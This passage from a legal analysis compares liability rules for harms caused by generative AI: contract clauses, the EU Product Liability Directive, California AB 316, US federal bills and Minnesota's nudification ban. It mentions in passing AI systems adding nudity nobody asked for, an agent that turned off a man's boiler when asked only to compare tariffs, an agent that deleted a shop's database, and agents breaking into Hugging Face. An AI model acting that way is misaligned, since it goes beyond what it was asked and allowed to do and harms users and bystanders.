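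St. Clair's case shows that a person can be a bystander to an image and still have a contract with the company that produced it. Many people who appear in Grok's images have X accounts, so a broad enough forum clause may cover them. But a forum clause decides only which court hears the claim. It does not make St. Clair responsible for what a stranger asked Grok to do, or for what Grok added.

Somebody without an account is in a stronger position than an account holder, because a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. In the class action, the plaintiff suing over her father's use of Grok does not appear to use X, and he could not sign away her rights by accepting the terms. Courts occasionally bind outsiders to a contract, for instance when those outsiders claim benefits under it, but being the subject of an unwanted image is not a benefit.

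An arbitration clause goes further than a forum clause by sending the dispute to a private arbitrator, with no jury and usually no public record. A mother told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration over harm to her son, citing terms he had accepted at 15 that capped the company's liability at $100. Such a clause can limit the cost of resolving a weak claim, but it can also prevent courts from setting a precedent when a claim is strong.

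An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. xAI is relying on one against Harwood, but there may be little to cover yet, because Techdirt found no sign that his alleged victims had sued the company. The clause applies to any claim "in any way related to" the customer's use of Grok or its outputs. Read literally, it would make the journalist who asked for a festival video pay xAI's costs if Taylor Swift sued over the nudity that Grok added.

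In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that an indemnity covers a party's own negligence only if the contract says so expressly, and the court later extended the rule to strict liability. The indemnity clause that Techdirt quotes mentions neither negligence nor strict liability. If Texas law governs the clause, xAI may be able to recover the cost of Harwood's wrongdoing but probably not the cost of a defect in Grok.

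Indemnities between companies are more effective because both sides usually have lawyers and money. Developers commonly promise to protect business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, unless the customer switched off a filter. Promises to cover injuries are much rarer, so a deployer that wants one has to negotiate for it. A Texas statute generally requires a manufacturer to indemnify a seller of its defective product, except for losses the seller caused by carelessly altering it. These arrangements don't reduce what the injured person can claim. They determine which company ends up paying, though an indemnity from an insolvent app company is worthless.

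### Four cases compared

The allocations below assume that the court treats the software as a product and that the plaintiff can prove a safer design where state law requires one. No final judgment has applied these rules to a generative model's output, so the last column is inference.

| Case | Likeliest to bear design responsibility | Settled law in most states | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request, answered with escalated content | The developer, unless the deployer's instructions caused the escalation | Makers answer for defects in ordinary use, including to bystanders | The user's share is close to zero because the request was harmless |
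| A suggestive preset that goes further than its label | The company that wrote the preset, often developer and deployer in one | Foreseeable use, and even foreseeable misuse, does not excuse a defect | Choosing the label accepts some sexual content but not the undressing of a real person |
| An explicit harmful request that the model obeys | Mainly the user, for the wrongdoing; the developer only if its safeguards were defective | A wrongdoer is liable for deliberate harm, and a foreseeable crime need not excuse others | A filter that gives way to simple rephrasing may be a design defect |
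| A deployer's altered model that overreaches | The deployer, joined by the developer if the original model was defective or the developer helped to integrate it | Whoever adds a danger answers for it, and suppliers answer for defective components | Tests with and without the alteration can show which company's choices caused the excess |

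## Statutes that decide the question in advance

Courts have been applying rules they developed for cars, forklifts and mushroom guides to generative models. Legislatures can settle some of the same questions before anyone is hurt. The European Union has declared software a product, California has abolished one defence, and Minnesota has tried to ban a capability. Congress has considered several liability bills but appears to have passed none as of early December 2026.

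### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and imposes strict liability on manufacturers. Its definition of a product includes software, and a recital (an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation) explains that this applies whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A company therefore cannot avoid this liability by calling its chatbot a service, the argument social media companies made in the *K.G.M.* litigation. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

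Another recital excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken that position in *VI v. Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Developers will cite that case when a chatbot gives harmful advice. The claimant's best reply is that the fault lies in the software, because a chatbot generates its advice whereas the newspaper only carried it, but no ruling settles whether that difference matters.

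A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but the court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a company with a bad record cannot benefit from its customers' low expectations. A company also cannot protect itself by listing every conceivable danger in a warning. Geistfeld's proposal allowed this, which was its main weakness. Unlike in many American states, the claimant does not have to present a reasonable alternative design, although evidence of one would help. The existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

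Judges must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after its release affects its safety. According to a recital, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". That is as close as any of these laws comes to addressing excess output in general. But a recital does not bind courts by itself, and this one mainly concerns products that change after release. Most chatbots' parameters stay fixed until the developer updates them. If a fixed model behaves unexpectedly, the claimant's simpler argument is that it was defective from the start. Defects introduced by an update are also covered if the manufacturer controls the updates.

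The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive helps in two ways. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect in certain situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
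- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A company can still use the development-risk defence if it proves that nobody, inside or outside the company, could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the product. This defence conflicts somewhat with the recital on unexpected behaviour, since a developer could argue that nobody could have discovered behaviour that was unexpected. A court could reconcile the two by considering whether testing would have revealed the type of behaviour, such as adding nudity, rather than the particular picture. Member states may withdraw the defence for some kinds of product.

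### When and where the Directive applies

The Directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the law firm Reed Smith reports that the EU has since corrected it. Older products stay under the old rules. But under a recital, a substantial modification by software update counts as a new release, so a hosted model that its developer keeps changing could soon come under the Directive.

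Member states have until 9 December to write the Directive into national law. In June, about a third had published draft bills (Jones Day, 2026), which left many governments little time to pass a law. For the first year or two, the outcome of a case may depend as much on the country as on the facts. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the Directive against a private company. She would have to rely on national law based on the 1985 rules, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can, or claim compensation from the state for its delay.

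### An unrequested undressing under the Directive

Suppose an image tool launches in 2027 in a member state that has adopted the new rules. A user requests a video of a local singer at a festival, and the tool produces one that shows her undressed. The singer can sue even though she has never used the tool, because the Directive protects any person harmed by a defective product. The user's role does not reduce the company's liability to her.

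She has a good case on the defect. The public is entitled to expect that a request for a concert video will not produce nudity, and the result looks like an obvious malfunction. If the user had picked a "spicy" preset, the company might argue that the tool worked as designed. She could then ask for its test results, including any estimate of the excess rate, and argue that a defect was at least likely. American plaintiffs already have broad powers to demand documents, so disclosure brings her closer to their position. The development-risk defence would almost certainly fail, because journalists had reported this behaviour in 2025.

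Claimants will have the most difficulty showing damage that the Directive covers. It covers death, personal injury, property damage and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which Inside Privacy lists among the changes likely to lead to more claims. But under the recitals, a loss of privacy or a purely financial loss does not create liability by itself.

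| The singer's loss | Recoverable under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Therapy for depression that a doctor attributes to the video | Yes |
| Wages lost because of that depression | Yes |
| Distress caused by the diagnosed illness | Yes, if national law compensates it |
| Humiliation without a medical condition | No |
| A sponsor's decision to drop her | No, unless it results from the illness |

The rule could compensate a victim for only some of her losses. Megan Hurley, one of dozens of women whose pictures the same man had altered, told Minnesota legislators that she missed two months of work and went into debt while trying to recover and to help identify and notify the other women. Under the Directive she could claim for the weeks when a diagnosed illness kept her from working, but probably not for the time she spent warning others.

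The singer could also bring a claim under data-protection law, which allows compensation for non-material damage, or under her country's privacy law. The Directive does not affect those claims, but its presumptions would not help her with them. If someone died after talking to a chatbot, the Directive would plainly cover the family's loss, but the family would have to overcome the exclusion for information and prove what caused the death. The bicycle shop whose agent deleted its database could recover nothing under the Directive, which does not compensate companies or cover business data.

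### The defence that California abolished

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI autonomously caused the harm. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the defendant may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may blame another person or entity.

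Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Baker Botts, a law firm, more accurately describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". The developer of the agent that turned off an elderly man's boiler, when his son had asked it only to compare tariffs, may not argue that the agent decided this for itself. The developer may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the decision, that the boiler would have failed that night anyway, or that the son gave the agent too much access. A good lawyer can restate most of the autonomy argument as an argument about foreseeability.

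The bill should still stop a company from arguing that its own model is an independent wrongdoer whose act breaks the chain of causation, as a stranger's crime sometimes does. It should also keep a jury from assigning, say, 40% of the fault to the model, a share the injured person could not collect from anyone. The effect is smaller in a strict-liability claim, because a California manufacturer was already responsible for a defective design even if it had not foreseen the defect. The bill does not create a right to sue or classify a chatbot as a product. It is open to argument whether the bill applies to Adam Raine's death, which happened before it took effect.

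### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue their developers in federal court. Under the design-defect clause quoted by congress.wiki, the plaintiff would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that without it the product was "not reasonably safe". This test repeats section 2(b) of the Third Restatement almost word for word. It would help plaintiffs a great deal in states whose courts doubt that software is a product, but it would help Californians much less because *Barker* already requires the company to justify its design.

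The bill drops the requirement of an alternative design if a design is "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define the term. The Restatement has a similar exception and gives the example of an exploding cigar. No safer version exists because the explosion is the point of the product, but a jury may still find it defective. The exception could therefore help a plaintiff suing over an app that only undresses people in photographs, but it would matter less for a general image tool that adds nudity unasked.

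A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. That would cover a company that retrained a model to remove its refusals. It is less clear whether a reckless system prompt, like the dieting app's, would count as a substantial modification.

Supporters say the bill would treat AI like any other product. Those quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement include a trial lawyers' association and a law firm that represents victims of social media, both of which have a professional interest in more lawsuits. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. That prediction looks exaggerated, because most of the largest states already apply a rule similar to the bill's clause on alternative designs, or a stricter one. The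 bill was still in committee in mid-2026 and appears to have made no progress since. It will expire if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Senator Hawley held a hearing on agents on 30 September and called for new rules. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking in both civil and criminal law, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). The bill could cover cases where an agent breaks into a system and no person intended it to, a gap that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Amazon's case against Perplexity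 may have left. Its effect would depend largely on what a company had to know or intend before it was liable.

Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* calls it draft legislation. Contracts and the economic-loss rule leave bystanders worst placed, so a bill for them could change more outcomes than another bill for users. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks.

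Senate negotiators had been discussing a broader bill since September. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, says that under the bill the commerce secretary could require developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of the same report, adds that Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. It names the negotiators as John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, and says that President Trump hinted he would not sign such a bill. Unlike the other proposals, this one describes a duty that the government would enforce, and the reports mention no new right for injured people to sue.

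### Overriding state law

The Senate draft would also preempt, or override, state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). An earlier attempt at preemption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

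For someone injured by a model, the wording of any preemption clause could matter more than the new federal duty. AB 316 is clearly an AI law, but *Barker* is a general rule about products, and a federal statute might not preempt it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), however, the Supreme Court held that a patient could not sue over the design of a balloon catheter that burst in his artery. The federal statute on medical devices barred state "requirements" that differed from the federal ones, and the court ruled that tort duties were requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a woman sue over a drug's warning label after an injection caused her to lose an arm, because the statute on drugs had no such clause. If Congress barred state "requirements" for AI models without expressly preserving tort claims, a developer could use *Riegel* to attack almost every design claim against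 it.

### Minnesota's ban

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" pictures with it or doing so on a user's behalf. To nudify means to show an identifiable person's intimate part that the original picture did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it is theirs. Victims can recover up to three times their actual damages, including mental anguish, as well as punitive damages, without proving a defect, a safer design or a medical condition. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation. Tools such as conventional photo editors are exempt if using them to nudify pictures takes real technical skill.

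The law took effect on 1 August 2026 but is now on hold. xAI had sued five days earlier. In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not consider whether the company was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and neighbouring states, blocked the law while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is weak evidence of how the case will end.

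xAI accepts that the state may act against people who distribute fake nudes without consent. Its objections, described by Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*, are that the ban covers images to which the person agreed, includes body parts that people routinely show in public, and gives no protection to a company that tries in good faith to comply. Texas chose a milder rule. There, a site or app owner is liable if it knew that the person had not consented, or if it failed to remove the image promptly after a complaint.

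The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) replies that the law regulates a tool's function, not speech, and cites *Garcia* in support. It argues that rules on distribution come too late because the injury occurs when the tool makes the image, and that more than half of victims do not know who did it. It adds that xAI admits it can turn the feature off selectively. That admission is strong evidence that complying is feasible. The state is less convincing on consent when it says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. A patient may want to see how her body might look after surgery, which she cannot photograph beforehand.

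The size of the penalty changes a company's calculation. Under the risk-utility test, the hypothetical image service described earlier did not need a $3.5 million second filter to reduce the 100 unrequested sexual images a year that its first filter missed. If Minnesota's law applied to all 100, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. The second filter would remove 90 of them and cut the maximum penalty by $45 million, so the company would install it. It might also install the crude filter that wrongly blocks one request in twenty, or withdraw the feature. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

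The ban may apply less clearly when a tool adds nudity unprompted than when a user requests it. It forbids letting a user use a service "to nudify", or nudifying "on behalf of a user". If someone asks for a festival video and the tool adds nudity, the company could argue that the user was not using it to nudify anyone and that it did not do so on the user's behalf. The company could also argue that the definition compares the result with an original picture, while the Taylor Swift video began with a still that Grok had generated. A judge might reject both arguments because the legislature clearly wanted to stop the images whatever the user had typed, although the drafters seem to have had a malicious user in mind.

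### Legislation or case-by-case law

The best argument for legislation is that courts have been slow to answer basic questions. The Directive defines products to include software, while American judges remain divided on the question and cases such as *Garcia* settle before an appeal. A statute also covers injuries that tort law handles badly, such as the humiliation of a bystander, and a state can enforce it for victims who never find out about the images or cannot afford a lawyer. Developers can learn from a statute what to build before they release a model, rather than from a verdict years afterwards.

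Legislators, however, have to describe the danger in advance, and they tend to base the description on the most recent scandal. Minnesota's wording shows how a law can miss a closely related harm. The EU took almost 40 years to replace its 1985 Directive, while the California courts have adjusted *Barker* repeatedly in the same period. A broad ban can also affect harmless uses, and a court may suspend it within weeks. Dickinson prefers to let courts adapt general principles, and that approach is strongest for conversation, because nobody can yet write a precise rule about how much a chatbot should agree with a lonely person.

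The choice is also less stark than it looks, because most of these statutes leave the hardest question to a judge or jury, who must decide what safety the public is "entitled to expect", which designs are "manifestly unreasonable" or what steps are "reasonable". Legislation works best on matters that do not depend on the details of a model, such as whether software is a product, who must hand over test results and which injuries count. A ban makes sense for a capability with few legitimate uses, and realistically undressing identifiable people in images without their consent is a good candidate. For most other kinds of excess output, a legislature defining the defect itself would probably do worse than a court that can examine the transcript and the excess rate.
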